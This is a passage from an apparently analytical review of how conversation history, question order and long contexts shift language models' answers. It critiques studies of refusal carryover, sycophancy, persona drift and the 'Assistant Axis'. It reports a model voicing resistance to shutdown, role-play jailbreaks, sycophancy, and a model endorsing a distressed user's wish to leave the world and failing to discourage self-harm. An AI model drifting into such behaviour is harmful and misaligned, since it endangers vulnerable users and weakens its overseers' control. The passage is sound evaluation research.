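$$(1-r)\,\big[\,p_1(1-p_2) + (1-p_1)\,p_2\,\big]$$

Swapping the two questions leaves this unchanged, so the equality holds exactly. Copying still produces an order effect of r(p₁ − p₂) on question 2. With r = 0.42, it would raise Clinton from 50% to 57.6% and lower Gore from 68% to 60.4%, almost exactly what Gallup found. But it would also make 29% of people give different answers about the two men, when only about 22% did, so copying alone doesn't explain the poll. It fits the wider set of human surveys even less well, because it predicts larger order effects where the two first-place ratings are further apart, and Kang reports a correlation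 of only 0.04.

A failure rules out the standard quantum theory and little else. For example, a respondent who is simply more likely to repeat a "no" than a "yes" will generally fail. In Kang's test, 13 of the 18 pairs failed and 5 passed. But letters served as labels in 13 of the 18 pairs, and 4 of those passed with one assignment of letters and failed when the letters were swapped. When answers are this close to certain, one flipped answer can decide the result, so both counts are weak evidence of how the model arrives at its answers.

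### Whole questionnaires

Many studies of models' values and personality use questionnaires with dozens of items. As *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) describes, some researchers give each item separately, which rules out item-order effects. Others keep earlier items and answers in the context.

Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements*, present PERSIST, a test of 25 open models with over 2 million responses. They used a 44-item questionnaire on the five standard personality traits and a 27-item one on Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. Each model answered the items one at a time, in 250 random orders, with its earlier answers still in the context. Other runs reworded the items in 100 ways or removed the conversation history.

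Tosato and colleagues set the temperature to 0 for these runs, so sampling added no variation. Without conversation history, shuffling the items made no difference, because each item's context was the same in every run. With history, the same model gave different answers to the same item in different orders. Larger models varied less, but they also gave more extreme answers, and the paper points out that a model already near the end of the scale has less room to vary. Even models with more than 400 billion weights had a standard deviation above 0.3 on a five-point scale. For comparison, a model that answers 4 in nine orders out of ten and 5 in the tenth has a standard deviation of 0.3. Tosato and colleagues conclude that current models may lack the foundations for consistent behavior, which is a lot to infer from this moderate amount of variation.

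Variation increased in most cases when models reasoned before answering, including for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1. This result is harder to interpret because those runs used a temperature of 0.6. Each run used a new question order, but random sampling could also change the answers, especially over a long chain of reasoning.

Averaged scores can hide changes in single answers. *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models* (2023) reports no significant effect of item order on the trait scores of GPT-3.5-Turbo. The largest difference between orders was 0.17 on a five-point scale. But a trait score averages about nine items, so changes in opposite directions cancel out. A safety evaluator who relies on the answer to a single question about shutdown has no other items to average out an order effect.

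*Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) compares order effects with a noise baseline. The researchers had Gemini play 1,144 invented Koreans and fill in a whole survey on media use in a single request. When they repeated the survey in the same order, up to 14% of the personas changed their answer to a given question. When they shuffled the questions, up to 32% did. More than half of that 32% is therefore probably due to order, although the average error against the real survey changed only from 16.8 to 14.8 percentage points.

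It is less clear whether models are more sensitive to order than people are. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) describes an experiment about affordable housing in which asking about nearby projects before distant ones shifted an estimate of how much distance matters by 0.10 to 0.37 in four models. The shift in people was 0.04, but the 95% confidence interval ran from about −0.17 to 0.24, so the true shift could have been as large as the shifts in some of the models.

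### Consistency and copying

PERSIST also compared runs with and without conversation history, using reworded items. History made answers less consistent in the 19 models with fewer than 50 billion parameters and more consistent in the 4 larger ones.

Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *CAPE*, report more favorable results. They gave seven models, all now old, 120 personality items, either separately or in one long conversation. They ran the test three times, varying some detail such as the order of the options or the wording of the items, but never the order of the items. The table gives the percentage of items that received the same score in all three runs.

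| Model | Options reordered, no history | Options reordered, with history | Items reworded, no history | Items reworded, with history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 11.7 | 59.2 | 71.7 | 60.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 45.0 | 90.8 | 54.2 | 85.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 36.7 | 40.8 | 57.5 | 65.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24.2 | 43.3 | 28.3 | 65.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.3 | 25.8 | 55.0 | 50.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.5 | 35.8 | 46.7 | 73.3 |
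| Llama 3.1 405B | 54.2 | 66.7 | 54.2 | 63.3 |

Conversation history improved agreement for every model when the answer options were reordered, and for five of the seven when the items were reworded. The results for reworded items fit PERSIST fairly well, since history made the smallest Llama slightly less consistent and the two large ones more consistent.

Answers may become more consistent within a conversation because the model settles into its real character, or because it imitates its own earlier answers. Sandhan and colleagues attribute the gain to in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in its context. With the items always in the same order, imitation would produce this agreement even in a model with no character. If the first few answers are the same in each run, the later ones follow from them. In a different order, the model might settle just as firmly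 on other answers. History also changed the personality profiles, most of all for GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo, so the more consistent answers were not just less noisy versions of the answers given without history.

To test how much the models were copying their earlier answers, the researchers changed every earlier answer in the conversation to option C, "neither accurate nor inaccurate", which the models normally chose for only 2 or 3 of the 120 items. GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo then chose C about 30 to 35 times, while Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B switched to C completely. Gemini's and Llama's profiles also changed markedly with the order of the items, particularly when all the items on one trait came together, while the GPT models' profiles stayed stable in every order tested.

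Consistency in a long questionnaire is therefore poor evidence of a trait in Gemini and Llama. Sandhan and colleagues take the GPT models' resistance as a sign of intrinsic personality. That seems plausible, though a model that resists a long run of identical neutral answers may not resist a history of varied and believable ones. The test also can't distinguish a model that copies the letter C from one that has inferred it should be noncommittal.

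Some evidence suggests that keeping the conversation history does more than make models repeat earlier answers. When GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo played 32 fictional characters, keeping the history brought their personality scores slightly closer to human raters' scores for those characters. The average error fell from 6.94 to 6.45 for GPT-3.5-Turbo and from 6.67 to 6.42 for GPT-4-Turbo, compared with 8.21 for random answers. However, copying could account for the improvement if the early answers were mostly right.

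A model's self-reports can also stay steady while its behavior changes. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models playing strongly marked characters rated themselves almost the same at turn 18 of a conversation as at turn 6, with an average change of 0.20 points. Over the same turns, observers' ratings of how strongly the models showed the character fell by 2.7 to 4.0 points, depending on how the prompt described the character.

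## How one turn carries over to the next

When a model refuses two requests in a row, the second refusal may be carryover, meaning that the first made it more likely. But the model might instead have refused both requests in any order because they were alike, and the transcript would look the same.

### Comparing two histories

Carryover is the causal effect of an earlier turn on the answer to a later question. Take two histories, c and c′, that are identical except for one turn. The carryover from that turn to answer y is

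$$p(y \mid x, c) - p(y \mid x, c')$$

Suppose the model refuses at turn 3 of conversation c and complies at turn 3 of conversation c′. If it refuses request x 60% of the time after c and 50% of the time after c′, the carryover is 10 percentage points.

The size of the effect depends on the choice of c′. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026) tests models for biases in judgment with no earlier user turn, with a neutral one and with a biased one. The difference in results between no turn and a neutral turn is the effect of having any conversation, and the difference between a neutral turn and a biased one is the effect of what the user said. Comparing a biased turn with no turn would mix the two effects.

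Economists call the same thing state dependence, and they have a harder time measuring it. In *Nonparametric Inference on State Dependence in Unemployment*, Torgovitsky (2019) gives each person two potential outcomes for every time period, which are whether he would have a job if he had one in the previous period and whether he would have one if he didn't. Only one of the two happens. Torgovitsky shows that work histories alone are always consistent with state dependence explaining none of the persistence in the data and with it explaining all of it. With an added assumption about how stable the potential outcomes are over time, he estimates that state dependence explains at least 30–40% of four-month persistence in unemployment among American men with a high school education.

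An evaluator can get both outcomes from a language model by changing the turn and running the conversation again.

### Persistence without carryover

Heckman (1981) gives the classic account of the problem in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*. People who have been unemployed are more likely than others to be unemployed later. Unemployment may itself reduce their chances of finding work, for example because they miss work experience, and Heckman calls this true state dependence. Or some people may have had worse chances all along, in which case the dependence is spurious. A program that gets people into work for a few months has lasting effects only if the dependence is true.

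Heckman explains this with urns of red and black balls. Each person repeatedly draws a ball from their own urn, and red means unemployment. If every red draw adds red balls to the urn, it makes later red draws more likely. If people just put each ball back, but some urns held more red balls from the start, a red draw still predicts another red draw without affecting it. Heckman also describes an urn in which someone swaps a random share of the balls after every draw, whatever its color. Recent draws then predict the next one better than older draws do, but still don't affect it.

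In a conversation, the question largely determines the mix of balls. A conversation that moves gradually from topic to topic is like the urn with the swapped balls.

An invented example shows how large the spurious effect can be. Half the questions in a test are about weapons and half are about celebrity gossip. The model refuses 90% of the weapons questions and 10% of the gossip questions. The evaluator asks each question in a fresh context, so one answer cannot influence the next. The evaluator then orders the answers by topic, so nearly every question sits next to another on the same topic.

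After a refusal, the chance that the topic is weapons is 90%, so the chance that the next answer is also a refusal is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. By the same arithmetic, the chance of a refusal after the model complies is only 18%. The answers therefore look strongly dependent on one another. If the evaluator shuffles the questions, the chance of a refusal is 50% whatever the previous answer was.

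### Refusals in a row

In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) used six existing sets of questions to study whether three behaviors persist from one turn to the next in three open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and GPT-OSS 20B.

- Refusal: the requests came from SORRY-Bench and Do-Not-Answer, two collections of requests that a model arguably should refuse.
- Sycophancy, or going along with the user: in one set the user gives the right answer to a trivia question but claims to be usually wrong. In the other, the user claims expertise and gives a wrong answer.
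- Hallucination: this meant any wrong answer to a trivia question from Natural Questions or TriviaQA.

For each model and set, the researchers ran 100 conversations of 20 turns, with all earlier questions and answers in the context. Software then checked each answer for telltale phrases, such as "I cannot" for refusal. This puts every turn in one of two states, with the behavior either present or absent. A two-state Markov chain describes such a sequence by the probability of each next state given the current one. These are the average probabilities for SORRY-Bench:

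| | Refuses next | Complies next |
|---|---|---|
| Has just refused | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Has just complied | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The trace of this table is the sum of the two probabilities of staying in the same state, 0.90 + 0.67 = 1.57. If the next answer does not depend on the last, both rows are the same, with p in the first column and 1 − p in the second, so the trace is p + (1 − p) = 1 however often the model refuses. The trace minus 1 equals the difference between the rows, so here a refusal is 57 percentage points more likely after a refusal than after compliance. In a simple Markov chain, this gap shrinks by the same factor at each turn. After three turns it would be 0.57³, or about 19 points.

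Either probability alone can mislead. On Natural Questions, 74% of the answers that followed a wrong answer were also wrong. Simhi and colleagues interpret this as strong carryover, but their transition probabilities imply that about 70% of all answers to these questions were wrong. A wrong answer therefore raised the chance of another by only about four points, which is consistent with the low trace of 1.13.

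The main difficulty is that the order of the questions can produce spurious dependence between turns. To imitate a coherent conversation, Simhi and colleagues started with a random question and kept adding the unused one closest to it in meaning. A model that can't name the actor who played one minor character in a television series probably can't name the actor who played the next one either.

The weapons and gossip example has a trace of 0.82 + 0.82 = 1.64, higher than any average that Simhi and colleagues report, and it has no carryover at all. More generally, if pₜ is the chance of a refusal on the question at turn t and the answers don't affect each other, the trace is

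$$1 + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(p_t,\, p_{t+1})}{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}$$

where p̄ is the average chance of a refusal. The covariance is positive whenever questions that the model tends to refuse sit next to each other, and zero on average when the order is random.

Simhi and colleagues did try a random order. They also ran a test that keeps the question fixed, which gives the last column of this table:

| Questions | Sorted by similarity | Shuffled | Same question, different histories (Llama only) |
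|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, SORRY-Bench | 1.57 | 1.09 | 1.17 |
| Refusal, Do-Not-Answer | 1.59 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Sycophancy, user doubtful but right | 1.33 | 1.12 | 1.20 |
| Sycophancy, user confident but wrong | 1.14 | 1.06 | 1.13 |
| Hallucination, Natural Questions | 1.13 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| Hallucination, TriviaQA | 1.12 | 1.01 | 1.03 |

Shuffling removed most of the persistence, but it also separates similar questions, so the traces would have fallen toward 1 even if the models had ignored the history completely. Simhi and colleagues instead conclude that carryover needs a coherent topic. They may be partly right, since a refusal to explain one explosive could well affect the answer to a question about another explosive more than the answer to a question about gossip. The small amount of persistence left after shuffling can't come from similar neighbors, so it is a reasonable estimate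 of carryover between unrelated questions.

Two other results fit the similarity explanation at least as well. Refusals two and three turns back still helped predict the next one, though much less than the last turn did. A slowly changing topic could produce this pattern too, as with Heckman's swapped balls. The researchers also measured the angle between a model's average internal state when a behavior was present and its average state when the behavior was absent. Across models and datasets, larger angles went with larger traces (a rank correlation of 0.78), and they suggest that a large angle traps the model in its current behavior. But shuffling the questions barely changed the angles. Llama's angle on SORRY-Bench was 66.5 degrees with sorted questions and 69.0 with shuffled ones. If a large angle were enough to trap the model, refusals would have persisted in the shuffled conversations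 too.

### The same question after different histories

For the last column of the table, Simhi and colleagues cut each dataset to 200 questions before sorting, so that the same questions appeared in several conversations. They then compared Llama's answers to the same question when the previous turn had shown the behavior and when it hadn't. The sum of the two rates at which Llama stayed in the same state is comparable to the trace, but similarity between neighboring questions can no longer inflate it in the same way.

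When the question is held fixed, the excess over 1 for refusal falls from 0.57 to 0.17 on SORRY-Bench and from 0.59 to 0.05 on Do-Not-Answer. The excess for users who are confident but wrong barely changes. Simhi and colleagues report that refusal has the strongest carryover of the three behaviors, but with the question fixed, its carryover is not clearly stronger than that of sycophancy. Most of refusal's apparent persistence probably came from runs of requests that the models would have refused anyway.

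The comparison is rough because the main results average three models and this test used only Llama. The researchers also kept only questions that had come up at least once after each kind of answer. This tends to leave out requests in the middle of a long run of refusals, and Llama would refuse many of those requests after any history. Since such requests show no carryover, leaving them out may make the carryover look larger than it is.

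Even so, the test is good evidence that some carryover exists. The models always picked the most probable token, so apart from occasional rounding differences, only the conversation history can make Llama answer an identical question differently. Of the questions that came up more than once in the sorted conversations, Llama sometimes refused and sometimes complied with 9.7% on SORRY-Bench and 16.4% on Do-Not-Answer. The highest figure was 33.3%, for sycophancy toward a doubtful user.

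The test can't show which part of the history was responsible. Something at turn 2 might have caused the refusals at both turn 7 and turn 8, without the first refusal affecting the second.

Simhi and colleagues also ran GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on sorted questions, leaving out refusal. The traces for doubtful users were 1.23 and 1.40, and the others ranged from 0.99 to 1.14. These results resemble those of the open models and, like them, mix carryover with similarity.

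### Replacing the model's earlier replies

Editing the conversation history is a more direct method. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, gave five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, 627 tasks such as writing code, querying a database and solving math problems. The user either stated the whole task in a single message or revealed it piece by piece over several turns. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' scores were 0.137 to 0.224 lower when the task came in pieces.

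The researchers then replaced every assistant reply before the last in the finished multi-turn conversations with the word "Acknowledged". They left the user's messages unchanged and had the same model write the final answer again. Across 2,973 conversations, the average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577, with a 95% confidence interval for the gain of 0.013 to 0.041. Since only the model's earlier replies differed, the gain comes from removing them.

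The edited histories were also much shorter, which might have helped by itself, so Li and colleagues ran another version of 264 of the conversations, repeating the placeholder until it was as long as the original reply. The gain was 0.069 with the short placeholder and 0.068 with the long one, so the shorter history doesn't explain it.

Removing the earlier replies raised scores by 0.027 on average, about a seventh of the average loss from splitting up the task. The replies mattered more than this average suggests, because they helped in some cases and hurt in others. Without them, scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that involve calling software functions and fell by 0.133 on coding tasks, perhaps because an earlier draft of a program helps. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.149 lower overall without them. Among tasks that a model either passes or fails, removing the replies turned 303 of 595 failures into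 successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures.

To find out which replies matter, Li and colleagues used a method they call Turn Surgery:

1. Take a finished conversation and choose one assistant reply before the last.
2. Replace it with "Acknowledged", leaving everything before it unchanged.
3. Send the recorded user messages that followed, and let the model write all of its later replies again.
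4. Score the final answer and compare it with the original score.
5. Repeat this for each of the other earlier replies.

Because the model rewrites its later replies, the result includes indirect effects. If the reply at turn 2 led to a mistake at turn 4 that spoiled the final answer, the measured effect of changing turn 2 includes that harm.

The researchers applied the method to 237 conversations in which splitting up the task had clearly hurt the score. On average, replacing a reply made no difference in 57.6% of positions, improved the score in 31.5% and lowered it in 10.8%. The effect had almost no correlation with the reply's distance from the end of the conversation (−0.005), so an evaluator can't assume that the most recent reply has the most influence.

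In 63.7% of these conversations, at least one replacement improved the score. This probably overstates how often a single reply caused the failure. The researchers chose conversations that had gone badly, tried about six replacements in each, and compared the results with the original run. Some conversations would have gone better on a second try without any edit. Even at temperature 0, when Li and colleagues repeated the largest effect from each of 60 conversations, only 43 came out the same way in all three runs. If a failed conversation had a 5% chance of succeeding on any rerun, six reruns would produce at least one success 26% of the time. Replaying the conversations unedited would show how much of the 63.7% is noise.

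### Leaving out everything the assistant said

The tasks in that experiment were artificial because a researcher had split up a complete request. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) used 350 real conversations between people and chatbots. Four models, including GPT-5.2, answered the users' later messages with different amounts of the conversation history, and GPT-5 judged which answers were better.

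When Huang and colleagues replaced all earlier assistant replies with a placeholder and kept the user's messages, answer quality dropped modestly. It dropped a lot when they deleted the user's earlier messages too. Models therefore seem to get more of what they need for the next answer from the user's messages than from their own replies. One-sentence summaries of those replies often worked better than the full text, partly because people often change the subject. The researchers classify 36.4% of the later messages as new requests that make sense on their own.

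In the main experiment, the assistant replies in the conversation history came from the original logs, and other models had written them. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with each model's own replies in the history. In this version, two of the four models gave better answers when their replies were left out.

Huang and colleagues call harmful carryover "context pollution": errors, invented content or habits of style spread from a model's earlier replies into later ones. In one conversation, a user asks for code that uses UMAP, a method for plotting complex data, and later asks for a different method, t-SNE. The model's new code keeps a UMAP setting, which introduces a bug. Without the earlier reply in the context, the model wrote correct code. Across 150 conversations, a judge model found pollution in 104 of GPT-5.2's 729 answers (14.3%) and at least once in 39.3% of the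 conversations.

To check whether long contexts in general were the cause, the researchers took the 96 flagged answers in the three most common categories, replaced the earlier assistant replies with unrelated text of the same length, and ran GPT-5.2 again. The judge found no pollution in the new answers. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the judge was looking for mistakes repeated from earlier replies, and a model can't repeat a mistake from a reply that has been removed. Li and colleagues' length-matched comparison is the better control because it measures whether the final answer is correct.

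In one case, GPT-5.2 apologized for the "unrelated garbage text" in its earlier replies, although the researchers had inserted that filler. A model apparently treats any text in the assistant's turns as its own words.

### From tasks to values

These editing experiments measure performance on tasks that mostly have right answers, so carryover can raise or lower a score. A question about shutdown or honesty has no answer key, so an evaluator can only measure whether an earlier turn changed the answer and in which direction. Three other experiments provide evidence on judgments of this kind.

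The most tightly controlled of these studies is Armstrong's, which includes some evaluative questions, such as whether most politicians are honest. The two conversations in each comparison differ only in one token, the model's yes or no to the first question. The questions are related, but both conversations use the same ones, so their similarity can't explain a difference in the second answer. Armstrong also found a pattern in each model's internal activity that records which answer it gave. Removing that pattern left at most 17% of the carryover, while removing a random pattern of the same kind left at least 75% in the models trained to follow instructions. The earlier answer therefore affects the next one through a specific internal record. This is strong evidence of true carryover, but only across one step and with one-word answers.

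*Echoes of Deeds* (2026) gave eight models a record of morally good or bad past behavior, followed by a fixed decision with fixed options. The record had a statistically significant effect on the choices of five models, mostly shifting them toward consistency with the past behavior. One exception was Qwen 7B, which leaned toward the moral option after a record of bad deeds, as if to make up for them. When the same record described a different, named person, its effect was weaker in four models, but it still shifted the choices of three. The effect thus depends partly on whose past the record describes and partly on the content alone.

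Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, directly compared the influence of the model's words with that of the user's. They gave eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 78 moral dilemmas, each with a seven-point scale between two options. After recording a model's normal answer, they presented the dilemma again with a different position, which they described as the previous answer of the model itself, the user or another AI. The models were generally more influenced when the position was supposedly their own. Because the planted answer concerned the same dilemma, the experiment shows how readily a model sticks to an answer it has supposedly given, but not how much that answer would affect its response to a different question.

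In another experiment, Wang and Koch gave models an argument for a position at varying distances from the models' own. The models' average answers moved 30–50% of the way toward the position when it was one or two points away, but only 7–24% when it was four or more points away. When Wang and Koch repeated the procedure with factual questions on four models, this pattern mostly disappeared. Qwen-3.7-Max did not move on factual questions at any distance, although it did on moral ones. A model that resists pressure about facts may therefore still shift its position on a moral question, so a benchmark of questions with right answers could underestimate carryover in values.

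Replacing turns would also work on the forty-turn conversation about shutdown. Halfway through, the model said it found "fairly persuasive" the argument that having projects is a reason to go on existing. An evaluator could replace that reply with "Acknowledged", replay the user's messages many times and count how often the model says it would resist shutdown. If the rate stayed at 2%, the user's questions and the model's other replies would be enough to produce it. If the rate fell toward the 0.1% seen in a fresh chat, the replaced reply would account for most of the increase.

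The replay keeps the user's messages fixed, though a real user would have been responding to the changed reply. Li and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own work. If the user's next message begins "Since you find that persuasive", it no longer makes sense after "Acknowledged", and it also reveals the content of the deleted reply. The evaluator would have to rewrite that message too, and the experiment would then no longer separate the effect of the model's words from the effect of the user's.

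## How behavior drifts over long conversations

Early research on drift tested whether a chatbot keeps to the role its system prompt assigns. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Persona Drift in Language Model Dialogs*, had two copies of the model LLaMA2-chat-70B talk to each other for eight rounds under different system prompts. For example, one copy might be told "Always reply in French" and the other to be very cheerful. To test whether a copy was still keeping to its role at a given round, the researchers replaced the other copy's message with a fixed question, such as what to do in London as a tourist. A short program then scored the answer, which for the French prompt meant measuring how much of it was in French. In 200 such conversations, the model gradually stopped following its own prompt and began to take on the other copy's role.

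Their explanation involves attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text. For each new token, the model computes weights over all the earlier tokens. The weights add up to 1, so more weight on later text leaves less for the system prompt. In one component of a smaller model, the system prompt's share stayed almost constant while the model wrote an answer but dropped sharply from one turn to the next. The researchers call this attention decay and suggest that it contributes to drift, though they acknowledge that they only observed the two together. They also increased the weight on the system prompt, which kept the model in its role and reduced its performance less than two other methods did. This result fits the explanation, but extra weight would probably strengthen an instruction even if something other than attention decay had weakened it.

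*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites later studies in which several kinds of model follow instructions less reliably as conversations get longer, and suggests that sycophancy may make this worse.

### Four patterns that look alike

Two things happened at once in the 2024 experiment. The model lost its own role, and it moved toward its partner's. In general, a change over a long conversation can follow at least four patterns:

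- The model starts as its usual assistant character and moves away from it.
- The model starts in an assigned role and returns to its default.
- The model moves toward the views or manner of whoever it is talking to.
- The model wanders at random, so that each conversation ends somewhere different.

The first three are drift, because the change has a consistent direction. Random wandering isn't, since repeated sampling alone produces it.

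A single transcript can't show whether a model's answers are drifting in one direction or wandering at random. Suppose that in each of twenty replies, a model rates from 0 to 10 how strongly it would resist shutdown. If each rating differs from the last by a random step with a standard deviation of 0.5, then after n replies the ratings in different runs have a standard deviation of 0.5√n (ignoring the ends of the scale). After twenty replies that is 2.2 points, so a rise from 3 to 5 in one conversation would not be unusual. A systematic increase of 0.1 per reply would also take the rating from 3 to 5. Rerunning the conversation many times would distinguish the two, because the average final rating would stay near 3 with random steps alone and rise to about 5 with the systematic increase.

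### Away from the assistant

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for drift inside three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations, which one can treat as a point in a space with many dimensions. The researchers built their axis as follows:

1. Write five system prompts for each of 275 roles, such as ghost, jester or consultant, and have the model answer the same 240 questions under each prompt.
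2. Keep the answers in which the model really played the role, according to a judge model, and average their activations. This gives a point for each role.
3. Do the same for answers under a neutral system prompt or none, which gives a point for the default assistant.
4. Subtract the average of the role points from the default point. The resulting direction is the Assistant Axis.

A reply's position on the axis shows how closely the model's internal state resembles its default. The researchers also looked for the direction along which the role points differ most, without using the default, and found a similar one, with characters such as ghosts and bards at one end and evaluators and consultants at the other. When they pushed activations away from the default end of the axis, the models more often claimed to be a person or some other being. Pushing toward it made the models harder to trick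 into harmful answers through role-play.

To measure drift, Lu and colleagues had other models play users in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four domains. In coding and writing conversations, the three models drifted only slightly and stayed within the default range. All three drifted much further in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI, regardless of which of the three simulated users they talked to. The forty-turn conversation about shutdown belongs to the philosophical domain.

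It is less clear whether the length of the conversation caused the drift. The text of the latest user message explained 53–77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis. Replies tended to fall near the default after requests for checklists and technical explanations, and far from it after emotional disclosures and demands to know what the model experiences. If simulated users pressed harder as the philosophical conversations went on, the model may have responded to each message as it would have at the start. Sending the same message, like the fixed question about London, both early and late in a conversation would distinguish between the two explanations.

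The researchers also tested whether position on the axis predicts behavior. They created 2,750 opening exchanges by combining the 275 roles with ten harmless questions, and followed each with 440 harmful requests. The position of the first reply correlated with the rate of harmful answers at 0.39 to 0.52, accounting for about 15–27% of the variation. Replies near the default end very rarely led to harmful answers. Further away, the rate depended heavily on the role. "Angel" and "demon" are about equally far from the default, but the demon gave more harmful answers. The models were put in these positions by system prompts, so the correlation may not hold when a model reaches them through ordinary conversation.

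For ordinary conversation, the evidence comes from a few case studies. In one, Llama talked with a simulated user in emotional distress, moved steadily away from the default and eventually endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind. Lu and colleagues then replayed the same user messages with a limit on the activations:

$$h \leftarrow h - v\,\min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

Here h is the model's activations at one layer, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, and ⟨h, v⟩ is the activations' position on that axis. The formula raises the position to τ if it is below τ and otherwise changes nothing. With this limit applied at several layers, Llama detected the signs of a crisis. The user's messages were the same with and without the limit, so this is good evidence that the internal shift contributed to the harmful replies, though only in conversations that the researchers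 had picked as illustrations. On a larger set of role-play jailbreaks, the limit reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four ability tests.

### Long coding sessions

Sessions with coding assistants often run longer than fifteen turns. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) used 57 real working sessions that developers had donated, some with thousands of steps. They copied the context at various points, asked the model an unrelated question in the copy, and then discarded the copy so the question couldn't affect the rest of the session. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how much it sounded like the trained assistant. For example, when asked for its favorite programming language, a model scores 3 if it says it has no preferences and can score 0 if it commits to Python.

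The researchers asked the same questions after meaningless filler text of the same length and structure. The drift score is the difference between the two:

$$\Delta = \text{score after filler} - \text{score after the real session}$$

This removes any effect of length alone. In the main comparison, 23 models from ten organizations received snapshots of one 9,643-step session, and 17 of them had a Δ of at least 0.30. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.83, while Claude Opus 4.1 was close to zero. Newer models vary just as much. In a September 2026 extension, Claude Opus 5 reached 1.20 and GPT-6 was near zero.

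Across the 57 sessions, the gap was already there at the first snapshot, a tenth of the way in, and shrank slightly afterward. Shuffled text from real sessions, or text from an unrelated session, produced a similar gap. The models therefore seem to change their manner early, in response to real work of almost any kind, and then stay about the same. Context does affect their behavior, but the change isn't much like the slow movement that "drift" suggests.

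Compaction, which replaces old text with a summary, doesn't reliably undo the change. Over 169 compactions, Δ changed by an average of −0.03, well within the ±0.08 that the researchers had set in advance as no meaningful difference. A single short exchange did restore the assistant's manner in nearly all models, but it included a statement that the model has no aesthetic preferences, which is more or less the answer that the judge rewards.

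The size of the effect is uncertain. For Claude Sonnet 5, the average Δ over all sessions was 0.165 with the main judge, but five judges disagreed even on its sign. They agreed more closely on which models drift more. The main session was a Claude transcript, so most of the 23 models were continuing another model's words. A model that names a favorite language has changed its manner, which is weak evidence about its values. Its answers to factual control questions hardly changed.

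### Adding older messages

Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) built *DelusionEval* from the chat logs of 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. They cut the logs into 589 conversation histories of up to about 20 messages. The tested model receives the original conversation up to one of the user's messages and writes a single reply, which a judge model checks for behavior such as endorsing a delusion. Each test uses the original log, so the tested model's replies never change the conversation.

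To test the effect of context, the researchers added older messages from the same conversation to the start of these histories. With 350 more messages, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm when a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Because the recent messages stay the same, this test separates the effect of the history from that of the latest message better than the Assistant Axis conversations do. However, only moments deep in a conversation have 350 earlier messages, so the two rates may not cover exactly the same moments.

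Longer histories contain more bad replies for a model to copy, so Moore and colleagues estimated the effect of length while controlling for how often earlier replies had shown the same behavior. Each additional 100 messages still raised delusional behavior by about 4 percentage points and behavior such as romantic attachment by about 6. It also lowered attempts to discourage harm by about 4 points. Sycophancy and active help with harm showed no clear change. The experiment didn't compare these histories with irrelevant ones of equal length, so it can't show whether the content of the older messages matters or only their number.

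Selecting conversations for their harmful replies can exaggerate how often a model behaves badly. In Moore and colleagues' study, GPT-4o had written most of the original replies, and 86.2% of those in the relevant histories showed delusional behavior. When GPT-4o answered the same messages again, the rate was 50.3%. Moore and colleagues expected a drop because they had selected the histories this way, though the original chats may also have included system prompts or memories that the replay lacked.

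### Back to the default

Assigned roles often fade, as the 2024 experiment found. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (Reani, Zhang and Tian, 2026) tracked this over 100 turns. GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each responded to 100 fixed scripts of user messages three times, once with no assigned role, once with instructions to be sarcastic and once with instructions to be cold and machinelike. Because the user messages were the same each time, the difference between a model's responses with and without a role at any turn shows how much of the role is left.

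| Average distance from default on 7-point scales | Early turns | Late turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, sarcastic | 2.84 | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek-V3, sarcastic | 2.78 | 1.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, sarcastic | 3.80 | 3.65 |
| GPT-4o-mini, cold | 2.61 | 2.12 |
| DeepSeek-V3, cold | 2.71 | 1.96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, cold | 2.97 | 2.51 |

Sarcasm mostly wore off in two of the three models but hardly at all in Gemini, while coldness partly wore off in all three. The models returned more strongly to their usual behavior in conversations about finance, medicine and mental health than in those about entertainment. One weakness is that the paper doesn't specify whether the system prompt always stayed in the experiment's sliding window, which drops old text when a conversation gets long. If the prompt dropped out, the models no longer had the instruction, so they weren't ignoring it.

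Ordinary requests can also return a model to its usual behavior. In another of Lu and colleagues' cases, the first message told Qwen to play a broker who deals in insider information, and its position on the Assistant Axis dropped. Questions about the broker's past lowered it further, but requests for practical explanations gradually raised it to the default range. Qwen then refused to help with a fake passport in half of the reruns, although it had consistently answered the earlier unethical requests. An evaluator who asks a few neutral questions before the test question may therefore weaken the effect under study.

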